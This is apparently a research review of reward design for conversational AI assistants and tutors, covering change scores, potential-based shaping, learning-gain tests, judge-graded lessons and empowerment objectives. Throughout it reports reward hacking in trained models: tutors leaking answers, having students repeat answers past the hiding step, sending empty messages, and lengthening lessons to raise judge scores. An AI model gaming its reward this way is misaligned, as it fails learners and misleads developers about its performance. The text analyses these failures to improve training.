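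A developer could replace the emotional scores with Φ, but would have to guess a real user's thinking from what they type, whereas the simulated user in EIBench reports its own state. Rewarding each turn separately also makes the scores in the middle of the conversation matter again, which may do harm. If the scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, the turn rewards are −0.4 and +0.4. Their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and training discourages the first reply and encourages the second. If the first reply was a hard question that left the user struggling for one message before they worked it out, training discourages a reply that a good teacher might have chosen.

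### Adding the change to a task reward

Few developers would train only on the user's thinking. The natural design adds a change score to a reward for getting the task done, and a well-known theorem appears to make this safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. They showed that any reward of the form

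F = d·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

will do. Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. The discount factor d, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. (Rescaling the original reward is harmless too.) The technique is called potential-based shaping.

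In a conversation, the state is everything written so far. When d = 1, F is the change score. The theorem originally assumed that the agent sees the full state, but an assistant does not, because the user's thoughts and aims are hidden. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes later work that extended the theorem to partly hidden states, and the paper also extends it to potentials that depend on any set of variables.

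The catch is in how conversations end. The theorem covers tasks that go on forever with d below 1 and a bounded potential, or tasks that end in a state with zero potential. For an episode that stops after H steps, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the relation

shaped return = original return + d^H·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The first state is fixed before the policy acts, but the policy influences the last one, so maximizing the shaped return is a different problem from maximizing the original. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) proposed the standard remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the intuition that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, so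 the potential added last must be subtracted too. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove a version for a fixed number of steps and no discount, which suits a short conversation.

The remedy for the change score is to deduct Φ(T) at the end. Suppose an assistant makes two attempts at a conversation that opens at a score of 0.4. In attempt A, the assistant completes the task, which is worth 1, and the user's last message scores 0.2. In attempt B, the assistant fails the task, which is worth 0, and the user's last message scores 0.8. The change score has weight w.

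| | Total, general w | w = 1 | w = 2 | Total with the final deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: task done | 1 − 0.2w | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.4w |
| B: task failed | 0.4w | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4w |

Without the deduction, the failed attempt earns the higher reward once w exceeds about 1.67. With the deduction, attempt A's reward is always higher by 1, because the change score reduces to minus the opening score. The best policy is then the same as it would be without scoring the user's thinking.

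So the theorem protects the task reward by ensuring that the change score doesn't affect which policy is best. The score can still affect how quickly the policy learns, but not under whole-conversation GRPO, where the opening score is the same for every attempt and cancels. Where turns receive separate rewards, a potential helps if it indicates how valuable a state is for the task. A user's reasoning might be a decent guide to that value in a mathematics lesson, but it would be a poor one for the programmer in the earlier example who needed a configuration file, where the task succeeded with hardly any reasoning in the chat.

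A developer who wants users to think more has to leave the deduction out and accept that w determines how many completed tasks training will give up for a high score on the last message. This is a legitimate choice. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately uses a form of shaping that doesn't set potentials to zero at the end, after noting that zero potentials give every attempt that fails to reach the goal the same return. But the developer then can't cite Ng and colleagues as assurance that task performance is safe.

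The theorem also does not cover methods that use the formula to credit each reply only with the change right after it, as EIBench's turn rewards do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that single steps in a cycle can receive positive shaping rewards even though the total return is protected.

### Ceilings and drift

Change scores have two statistical weaknesses that GRPO's shared openings partly hide. One is a ceiling on how much a score can rise. A user who opens at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, while a user who opens at 0.2 can gain 0.8. If a method pools their conversations, most of the large rewards will come from users who opened with low scores, whatever the assistant wrote.

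The ceiling also narrows the spread of scores within a GRPO group, so dividing by that spread magnifies differences that may be only noise from the judge. If four attempts with the user who opened at 0.9 end at 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Zhu and colleagues limit this by never dividing by less than 0.1, which would shrink the advantages to −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. When they removed this limit, their trained model's score fell from +22.4 to +14.4.

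The other weakness is regression to the mean. Imagine a user whose messages score 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, whatever the assistant does. After a message at 0.3, the next one averages 0.5, an apparent gain of 0.2. After one at 0.7, it also averages 0.5, an apparent loss of 0.2. More generally, if the first and last scores have the same average μ and the same spread, and a linear relation with correlation ρ, the expected change with no help from anyone is

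(1 − ρ) × (μ − Φ(1)).

With μ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, users who start at 0.1 will gain 0.15 on average, and users who start at 0.8 will lose 0.2. A company that measured the average change among users who started out passive would therefore find a gain even if its assistant had not helped them.

Attempts that share an opening have the same drift, so it cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when turns of the same conversation are compared. If one message happens to score unusually low, the reply before it will probably get a negative change and the reply after it a positive one, even if neither reply caused the change.

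### What the user would have done anyway

Drift is one case of a more general difficulty. A user who has just found a bug may write three careful paragraphs about its cause after almost any reply, and a change score gives the assistant full credit for them. What the developer wants to know is how the user's next message compares with the one they would have written after some other reply. Let h be the conversation so far, a the reply under evaluation and a₀ a reference reply. The counterfactual score is

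C(a) = E[Φ(t+1) | h, a] − E[Φ(t+1) | h, a₀],

where E stands for the average over the different things the user might write.

A simulated user, unlike a real one, can answer the same message several times from the same state of mind. The developer freezes the conversation at h, adds reply a, samples several answers from the simulated user and averages their scores. The developer then does the same with a₀ and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose the user's last message scored 0.20, a is a question whose answers average 0.55, and a₀ is a plain explanation whose answers average 0.50. The question's change score is then 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, and its counterfactual score is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05.

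The choice of reference matters a good deal when somebody reports C(a) as a finding, because the same reply can look helpful compared with a curt answer and useless compared with a good explanation. It matters less in training, where sampling several replies to the same message and observing what follows is already a small randomized experiment. The reference term is the same for every reply to that message, so it drops out of the group comparison, just as the opening score did.

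The remaining variation is due to chance. If the user's next score varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single answer to each of two replies provides almost no evidence of a true difference of 0.05 between them. With n answers to each, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/n), so a developer would need about 128 answers per reply to bring it down to 0.025. Training averages over many conversations, so it can pick up small effects, but slowly.

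Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, built a system that could supply such estimates. Its "multiturn-aware reward" for a reply is the expected quality of the whole conversation if it continues from that reply:

MR(reply) = E[R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)].

To estimate the reward, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the user and averaged R* over three simulated continuations of up to two turns each. R* combines success at the task, an LLM judge's rating of the conversation and a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The researchers then used the candidate replies with higher values as the preferred examples in training. The reward is thus an expected level of R*, and the comparison comes from ranking replies to the same message. Wu and colleagues say this estimates a reply's counterfactual impact, which is reasonable as long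 as the simulated user behaves like a real one.

Including simulated future turns in the score changed which replies ranked higher. In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The base model wrote code at once and silently added steps the user hadn't requested, while the trained model first asked what the user wanted. A helpfulness judge rated the immediate code higher, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions because a correct program followed within the simulated turns.

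The version trained online on ranked pairs of replies did better than a baseline prompted to be proactive. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11 to 13 percent, and the share of hard mathematics problems answered correctly rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on document editing, but interactivity was also part of the reward. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and the work took 10.4 percent less time. One participant liked that the assistant made them think of new things, while another complained of having to repeat information.

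Replacing R* with Φ would turn this into a counterfactual reward for the user's thinking. Wu and colleagues did not do this, and parts of their design would work against it. Their judge grades how engaging the assistant is and whether it asks relevant questions, so its rating is a response-side score. The text penalty, at the setting used for code and mathematics, subtracts 0.15 when a user writes a 300-token explanation (a token is a word or part of one). Wu and colleagues also prompt the simulated user to minimize its effort and to be vague at first. Any measured effect on thinking would depend on such instructions, whether or not the simulation is realistic.

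### Reading the user's next message as evidence

Running extra simulations for every reply is expensive. A cheaper method takes the user's next message as evidence about the reply just before it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, do this in a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). They train customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and also operate tools, for example to change a booking. With each message, the simulated user emits a private label for what it is doing, and the program converts the label to a number:

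- +1 if the user confirms something, closes the matter or supplies information the agent asked for;
- 0 if the message is vague or malformed;
- −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind.

The program then compares these numbers across several attempts at the same point in the conversation, as GRPO does with rewards, and adds half the result to the advantage from task success.

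"The same point" means the same turn number, so the attribution problem arises again. By the fourth turn, one attempt may have reached the final confirmation, while in another the assistant is still establishing who the customer is. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also state that a reaction need not be caused by the reply it follows and that their method is not potential-based shaping.

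The method still improved task success compared with the same training without reactions. Averaged over nine sets of tasks and three training runs, success rose from 34.7 to 40.6 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for one with 14 billion. Most of the gain came from two sets of telecom tasks, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. Over the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

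Control experiments, each a single run of the smaller model, suggest that the reactions carried real information. Success was 39.4 percent with FACA and 34.7 percent without it. Moving each reaction by one turn gave 33.9 percent, assigning the signs at random gave 32.7, and reversing them gave 15.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the next message helps when it reveals a consequence of what the agent just did, as when a customer reports that the phone still has no signal. A user who thinks hard and then types "ok" reveals no such consequence. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, likewise consider the feedback implicit in people's messages useful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

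FACA gives several user reactions the wrong sign for a reward on the user's own thinking. The agent loses a point when the user challenges a solution, although an objection with reasons is generative activity, and gains one when the user simply agrees. During training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of positive reactions rose from 70 to 83 percent, partly because the simulated users confirmed more often. More confirmation is probably good in customer service, but in a conversation about whether to leave a job, it could mean that the user has stopped pushing back.

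FACA's training logs also show how much an added score can influence training at half weight. In 39 percent of the smaller model's groups and 31 percent of the larger one's, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so the task reward gave no attempt an advantage and any push on the policy came from the reactions. If the added score measured the user's thinking, only that score would favor some attempts over others on tasks the assistant always completes, which are often the tasks where users least want to be made to think.

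### A tutor rewarded for "cognitive lift"

The published system that sounds most like a change score for thinking is a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, wanted it to lead a child towards an answer with questions, as a Socratic teacher would. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, and trained it to imitate 797 dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from the logs of a school question-and-answer service and the rest synthetic. They then applied GRPO with the reward

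R = α·R_cog + β·R_eng − γ·R_dir.

R_cog is the cognitive lift. An LLM judge places the child's last message and the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of intellectual demand that runs from remembering (1) to creating (6), and the reward is

R_cog = (level of the tutor's reply − level of the child's preceding message) / 5.

R_eng, the engagement proxy, rates the tutor's reply between 0 and 1 for surface features, such as analogies and rhetorical questions, that were correlated with follow-up questions in the logs. R_dir is a penalty for leakage. Each question has a list of key scientific terms that the child should discover, and R_dir is the share of those terms that appear in the reply when the child hasn't just used them. If the list has four terms and the reply contains two, one of which the child had just used, R_dir is 0.25.

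The weight γ therefore applies to the leakage penalty, not to the lift, and is not a discount factor, as γ usually is. The lift is measured from the tutor's reply, and the child's next message is not part of the reward. Suppose a child asks a level 2 question, why plants need sunlight, and the tutor responds with a level 4 question, what would happen to a plant kept in the dark for a week. The lift is 0.4 before the child replies.

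Subtracting the level of the child's message makes no difference here either, because GRPO compares eight replies to the same message and that level cancels. What remains is a reward for the level of the tutor's own reply. Across different messages, a given reply oddly scores highest on this term when the child's thinking is at its lowest level, and the tutor can gain almost nothing once the child has reached level 5.

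To evaluate the tutor, Wang and colleagues gave it 30 new questions and up to four rounds with a simulated child. A conversation counted as a success if the child stated the target idea and the tutor had used none of the key terms.

| Version | Success | Leaked a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30% | 30% |
| Imitation only | 50% | 27% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with γ = 0.2 | 43% | 23% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with γ = 0 | 63% | 13% |

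The version trained with no penalty for leaking performed best and also leaked least. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints, and so worked against the engagement term. That may be right, but the last two rows differ by six questions out of 30 in success and by three in leakage. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the difference in success is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.13.

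The paper's own search over reward weights makes the comparison look even less reliable. Wang and colleagues scored each setting by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. They report that every trial with γ of at least 0.2 and β of at most 0.4 scored below zero, yet the version in the table with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4 scored 0.32. Results vary too much under similar weights to show what a single weight does.

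Wang and colleagues varied the reward's components only by setting γ to zero. They did not test the lift without the engagement proxy, or the proxy without the lift, so the experiment cannot show how much the lift contributed. The child's own words count only in the evaluation, where the child is simulated and needs to state the idea only once, while still talking with the tutor.

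## Rewarding what the user can do alone afterwards

The scores described so far all come from the conversation, and a user can look busy in a conversation without getting better at anything. The main alternative is to give the user a problem to solve without help after the conversation, and reward the assistant based on the result. This is meant to measure learning gain, which is how much better a person does unaided after the conversation than before it. Researchers have built this reward mostly for mathematics tutors, with a simulated student taking the test.

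### Testing the student on the same problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor, the same small model used for the "cognitive lift" science tutor. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size that could solve about a quarter of the problems on its own.

For each problem, tutor and student hold eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student writes K = 8 solutions with the conversation still in view. The post-dialogue solve rate is the share that reach the right answer:

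r_sol = correct answers / K.

Sampling eight answers makes the score depend less on one lucky or unlucky attempt. A third model then judges the conversation with two prompts. One asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or the key steps. The other asks whether the tutor's messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge answers each prompt twice, and r_ped is 1 if all the verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

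r = r_sol − λ × (1 − r_ped),

so λ is the price of a rejected conversation. Suppose one tutor dictates the solution, after which the student gets all 8 answers right but the judge rejects the conversation. Another tutor gives hints, after which the student gets 4 right and the judge accepts. The first tutor earns 1 − λ and the second 0.5, so training favours dictation whenever λ is below 0.5.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor for each of several values of λ and tested them all on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family.

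| λ | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine conversations out of ten, and its students' solve rate rose the most. A higher λ generally meant less leakage and a smaller rise. But the tutor trained with λ at 1.25 leaked less and raised the solve rate more than the one trained at 1.0, so a developer can't set the balance precisely by choosing λ. A tutor trained on the judge's verdicts alone leaked in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Its students' solve rate rose by just 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model, so a tutor can evidently satisfy a judge of teaching style without helping the student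 much.

Neither of the judge's prompts told it to check the tutor's mathematics, although a wrong answer does also lower the solve rate. In one of the paper's own examples of good guidance, from the tutor with λ = 0.75, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the answer should have been. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor gets the student to work out that 9² is 81, then leaks a wrong answer by saying that the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and then asks the student for the answer.

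The larger weakness is that the student is tested on the problem it has just discussed, with everything the tutor wrote still in front of it, so it can pass by copying. Rewarding the solve rate therefore encourages the tutor to tell the student the answer, while the penalty discourages it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning more accurately.

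### Hiding the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a later paper by two members of that team and a third researcher, takes up the problem. Its title comes from research on older tutoring software, which found that students get stuck with too little help but learn nothing if the tutor does the work for them. The paper's method, Eduardo, gives a single reward at the end of a conversation of up to 22 turns, with no feedback on individual turns. It sets three conditions on how that reward measures learning.

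The test problem has to be new. If the lesson was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The method is the same but the answer changes from 53 to 50, so remembering the old answer doesn't help.

Before the test, the program also replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages in place, so only what the student wrote can help. This comes close to rewarding generative activity, except that the student's words count only if they help with the next problem.

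Finally, the reward has to penalize the tutor for giving away the solution. A judge model checks whether the tutor did this or said anything incorrect. If it did either, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved.

For conversations that pass, the reward starts from normalized learning gain, a measure long used in physics education. Let *pre* be the share of 16 answers to the test problem that the student gets right without any conversation, and *post* the share it gets right afterwards. Then

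gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre) if post is higher than pre, and post − pre otherwise.

A student who goes from 4 right answers out of 16 to 10 moves from 0.25 to 0.625. The gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, so the student closed half the distance to a perfect score. A student who goes from 12 to 14 also gains 0.5, although the raw rise is only 0.125. This removes the ceiling problem of plain change scores. Losses have a separate rule that keeps them in proportion, since dividing a fall from 0.75 to 0.5 by the remaining 0.25 would give −1. The program also reduces positive gains when the tutor's turns run long.

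All attempts in a group at one problem share the same pre-test, so if every attempt shows a gain and passes the checks, a method like GRPO cancels the division used in the normalization. The division still changes the size of a gain relative to the fixed penalty for a rejected conversation. A raw rise of 0.125 becomes about 0.17 for a student who starts at 0.25 and 0.5 for one who starts at 0.75, while the penalty is 0.2 in both cases.

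### Telling and teaching earn the same gain

Macina and colleagues trained tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. On 494 new problems, training raised the student's average gain with the largest tutor from 0.22 to 0.29, and the tutor still handed over the solution in 9 percent of conversations. The researchers also had each tutor write the next reply halfway through a real lesson. A separate model, trained to recognize good teaching, scored the largest tutor's reply higher than the human teacher's 89 percent of the time, up from 82 percent before training. On a second collection of lessons, that figure fell from 84 to 82 percent.

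To find out what each condition contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time from the smallest tutor:

| Version | Average gain | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| With the same problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

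The 13 percent is less impressive than it looks because 27 percent of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything. In those turns, the tutor had used up its word limit on private reasoning. The comparison also uses only one training run per version.

Surprisingly, the gain column barely changes, although the tutor without the checks gives away the solution twice as often as the complete version. Even a tutor from the 2025 project, which gave the solution away in 83 percent of conversations, produced a gain of 0.13. Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward does not by itself distinguish teaching from giving away the solution. Hiding the tutor's words removes the advantage of giving the solution away, but training won't discourage this unless it also lowers the reward.

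That may be partly because the student is a language model, which gains about as much from a solution it has copied into its own messages as from one it has worked out. People may learn less from copying. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants who had asked for hints later did better than those who had asked for answers, though the participants had chosen which to ask for. If people do learn less from copying, a test with human students would penalize giving away solutions more than this one does.

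Leakage figures depend heavily on the judge. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29 percent of conversations in the 2025 study and in 93 percent in the later one. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because the later judge also counts naming the key method before the student has tried anything as a leak, and the tutor's instructions differed.

The reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's style show which techniques raised the reward in training. Requests for the student to justify something rose from 9 to 22 percent of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23 to 41 percent, while explanations fell from 19 to 4 percent. In one lesson, the student has to say which of two number sequences is arithmetic. The untrained tutor explains that one sequence adds 2 each time and the other multiplies by 2, and the student answers "Okay".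 The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student explains it.

But the trained tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, even though the reward was meant to measure what they could do alone. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, but the benefit appears over a series of problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

### Grading the whole conversation instead

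A test is not the only way to score a finished lesson. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, had an LLM judge read the complete conversation and grade the tutoring on eight dimensions:

- accuracy;
- not leaking the answer;
- completing the lesson;
- keeping the amount of information manageable;
- Socratic guidance;
- getting the student to reflect on their own reasoning;
- adapting to the student;
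- emotional support.

An unfinished lesson scores zero on all eight dimensions. The program compares several attempts with each other, as in GRPO, separately for each dimension, and then averages the eight advantages. If it averaged the raw scores first, a dimension with widely spread scores could dominate the result.

Chang and colleagues trained the judge model on about 803,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini-3-Pro. In 82 percent of 300 pairs of lessons, it picked the same lesson as experienced teachers. Agreement was 94 percent where the two lessons differed clearly in quality and 69 percent where they were close. The lower figure may be more relevant to training, which compares attempts by the same policy at the same problem.

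A newer Gemini model gave the tutor an average score of 69 out of 100 before training and 84 after. The tutor's score for getting students to reflect rose from 37 to 83. This evaluator comes from the same family as the model that labelled the judge's training data, so the two may share some biases. Blind comparisons by human teachers are firmer evidence. The teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one in 64 percent of cases and the untrained one in 31 percent, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to the trained tutor.

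Grading conversations risks rewarding a tutor for longer lessons, because more rounds give it more chances to ask, encourage and adapt. When Chang and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning, the judge's average score rose from 82 to 89 while lessons grew from about 7 rounds to 17. A penalty for extra turns brought lessons back to about 7 rounds, and the final average was 93. Long lessons are also harder to grade. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), which trains simulated students, cites a benchmark on which LLM judges became much less accurate as interactions grew longer.

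PEARL's advantage is that a judge can grade a lesson without setting the student a second problem. But the reward never depends on whether the student can do anything afterwards, and Chang and colleagues leave learning gains in real students to future work. Those gains may not follow, since the 2025 tutor trained on verdicts alone produced the smaller rise in its students' solve rate.

### Evidence from real students

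*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on later performance with 113 university students. The students spent about five hours learning logic proofs with a tutoring program that has no chatbot. After each exercise, the program selected a guided example, a buggy example or an ordinary problem to solve from scratch. In a guided example, the student fills in missing justifications (active on the ICAP scale). In a buggy example, the student finds and corrects planted errors (constructive).

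The researchers assigned students to one of three policies. The first chose exercises at random. The second chose at random between problems and examples, but gave guided examples to students with a low estimated mastery of the rules and buggy ones to students with a high one. The third came from reinforcement learning on records of 103 earlier students, with the reward

R = test score × (1 − time),

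where both quantities run from 0 to 1. An exercise that takes 0.2 of the maximum time and goes with a test score of 0.8 earns 0.64. If it takes 0.5 of the maximum time, it earns 0.4.

| Policy | Problems | Buggy examples | Guided examples | Average post-test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 33% | 27% | 65.7 |
| Mastery estimate | 43% | 32% | 25% | 72.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35% | 4% | 60% | 72.5 |

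Both adaptive groups scored significantly higher than the random group. The scores combine accuracy, speed and proof length, and accuracy alone did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis also appears to treat the six problems each student solved as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Tithi and colleagues report normalized gains of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.46, which are hard to reconcile with the other figures. The random group averaged 70.2 on the easier pre-test and 65.7 on the post-test, which gives a normalized gain of (65.7 − 70.2) / (100 − 70.2), or about −0.15. Gains calculated student by student can differ from this, but the raw scores are safer to rely on.

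The mastery policy set almost the same mix of exercises as the random one, so its students did better without doing more constructive work. The two policies differed in which student got which exercise and when. A reward that adds up constructive activity would have given the two policies about the same score. The reinforcement learning policy almost eliminated the constructive examples, and its students did just as well on the test.

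Constructive work may not have been worth the extra effort here. Or the reward, which penalized time spent, may have pushed the policy towards the quicker exercise regardless of its long-term value. Tithi and colleagues consider both explanations possible and suggest that future systems reward productive struggle as well as performance. Their experiment had no version without the time factor and no later test, so it can't show which explanation is right.

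*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that did measure a later outcome. The trial was a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, which was instructed to hold back answers until they had made a real effort. A random half got a fixed sequence of practice problems, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of the problems for the other half. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

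A language model rated the quality of each student's conversation with the chatbot and counted serious attempts at the problem. The algorithm used these measures as evidence of how much the student knew, not as a reward, and planned the sequence of problems that it predicted would lead to the best performance. A user-side score can therefore be useful in training or planning even when the system isn't trying to raise it.

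Both trials show that choosing exercises to improve later performance can help real students. But neither trained a chatbot's replies on real test results, so they don't show that the mathematics tutors above would also help real students.

### How well the approach stands up to objections

The argument for rewarding test results is that empty activity should not raise them. This holds up fairly well, although some policies learned workarounds. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which moved the answer into the part of the conversation that the program doesn't hide. Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for the gain that the student made by itself. Because the test alone didn't prevent this, the researchers rejected conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write, and had another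 judge monitor how much independent work the student did.

These systems teach mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can mark a solution. There is no general method yet for subjects whose answers can't be checked this way. PEARL's judge could in principle grade a lesson on essay writing, but the reward would then no longer measure what the student can do.

Researchers have made more progress on the simulated student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, calls reliance on a believable simulated student in both training and evaluation the field's most overlooked problem. Eduardo's student is frozen, so its internal settings never change, and it "learns" only in the sense that the text in front of it changes what it can do. It can't forget the lesson overnight or get discouraged. Macina and colleagues argue that its mistakes are at least genuine, because the model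 isn't pretending to make them, but they concede that a tutor may overfit to one student's failings. PEARL partly addresses the overfitting concern, because its tutor improved by 11 to 15 points with each of three different simulated students.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated students on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. Each simulator learned first from many people's records and then from one person's. In chess, the simulators predicted the person's move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 when it was told to imitate the same player. Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to reward a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor as more accurate and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student.

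Those ratings assess the advice, though, and don't measure how well anyone played chess afterwards. Yang and colleagues also measured how readily a simulator takes advice by checking whether it moves to the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance. A simulator that always followed the advice would get a perfect score, even though real students sometimes don't follow it. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so there was no record of the real learners responding to it.

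Most conversations with an assistant have no post-test, and none of this work addresses that. A developer could write a post-test for a student stuck on fractions, but someone who has asked for a letter in Polish has no second letter to translate and may not want to learn Polish.

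## Rewarding the user's control over what happens next

Another alternative to scoring the user's thinking is to reward the assistant for leaving the user in control, so that what the user does affects what happens next. This requires no test after the conversation, and the assistant doesn't have to know what the user wants. Researchers call this kind of control "empowerment". They developed the idea for robots and games, and have only recently applied it to assistants that write.

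### Control in bits

Suppose a user tells an assistant which of two trains to book, and picks each train half the time. An observer who hasn't seen the user's message has a 50 percent chance of guessing the booking. After reading the message, the observer knows it for certain. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the user's action A and a later state S, it is

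I(A; S) = E[log₂(P(s | a) / P(s))],

where P(s) is the probability of a state before anyone knows the action, P(s | a) is its probability given the action, and E is an average, as before. With two trains, the result is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. With four equally likely trains, it is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits.

| Situation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Two trains, each picked half the time | 1 |
| Four trains, each picked a quarter of the time | 2 |
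| Four trains, but the assistant books the same one whatever the user says | 0 |
| Two trains, and the assistant books the wrong one 10 percent of the time | 0.53 |
| Two trains, and the user picks the early one 90 percent of the time | 0.47 |
| Two trains, and the assistant always books the one the user rejected | 1 |

The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over every way the user might act. The user who nearly always takes the early train therefore still gets the full bit, because they could take the other one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states a person can reach.

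Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does while the assistant acts:

effective empowerment = E[Σ dᵗ · I(person's action at step t; future state | state at step t)].

The sum runs over all steps, and d is again the discount factor. The assistant can raise the total by changing what the person's actions lead to, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way.

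Realistic environments have too many possible future states to list, so Myers and colleagues estimate the quantity with neural networks. One network learns to recognize likely futures from the current state and both parties' actions, and another does so without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores, which is larger when the person's action helps more in predicting the future. In tests on the cooking game Overcooked, with a program playing the person, teams with this assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91 in three kitchens. Teams scored 59, 6.0 and 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 60, 6.0 and 39 with one designed to infer the person's goal.

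Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward,

where β describes how consistently the person picks better actions and e is about 2.72. The proof looks far into the future and assumes that the person can eventually reach any state. It also assumes that their wishes are spread evenly over all possible states, whereas most people care about very few of them.

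*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without that last assumption. A person has three steps and one of four possible goals. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven useless switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so their maximal empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal reachable, which allows 13 distinguishable courses of events, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment will act like the first one.

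This example is less of a problem for effective empowerment, because a person who ignores the switches and keeps trying for their goal generates no information with the first assistant and 2 bits with the second. But if they start flipping switches at random, the useless board can again score higher. Neither version gives a lower score to the assistant that always books the rejected train, because mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which request.

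*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids both problems by defining power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. Under this definition, the assistant that books the wrong train gives its user no power. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which goals count and predict how a person would pursue each one.

### Writing the obvious part and stopping

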